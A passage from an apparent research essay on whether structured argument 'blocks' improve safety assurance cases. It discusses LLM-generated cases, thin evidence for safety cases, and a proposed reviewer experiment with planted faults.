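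They also compared cases written by language models with cases written by people, and found them 50% to 80% similar. The models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. Similarity is also a poor measure of quality, because a generated case could match the human version almost everywhere and still omit a critical hazard, or differ from it because it was better.

If AI can fill in the blocks, authors may need less help choosing them but may also learn less. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who do so despite struggling. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote them. An engineer who has to decide whether the property of a pump carries over to the whole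 plant may discover the circuit breaker problem, which an engineer who accepts a ready-made side-claim may miss.

None of this settles whether the blocks improve the finished case. In 2014, Bloomfield and Netkachova wrote only that the blocks "might" make claims more precise and efficient. The reviews of frontier AI cases found faults while using the blocks, but had no comparison group. Evidence for the value of safety cases in general is also scarce. Habli and colleagues call it "poor" and list a lack of control studies, public examples and funding among the obstacles. They doubt that senior managers would approve the expense of assuring the same system twice just to compare methods.

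A smaller experiment could avoid that expense. Researchers could plant ten faults in a short case, write one version with blocks and another in free form, and count how many faults reviewers find in each. If reviewers found half of the faults in the free-form version and 65% in the block version, the researchers would need about 17 reviewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would need more if some reviewers were much better than others. Both versions would have to contain the same information, since otherwise reviewers might find more faults in the block version only because its side-claims gave them more to read. A third version, with side-claims but no named types, would show whether the five types add anything beyond stating each step's conditions.
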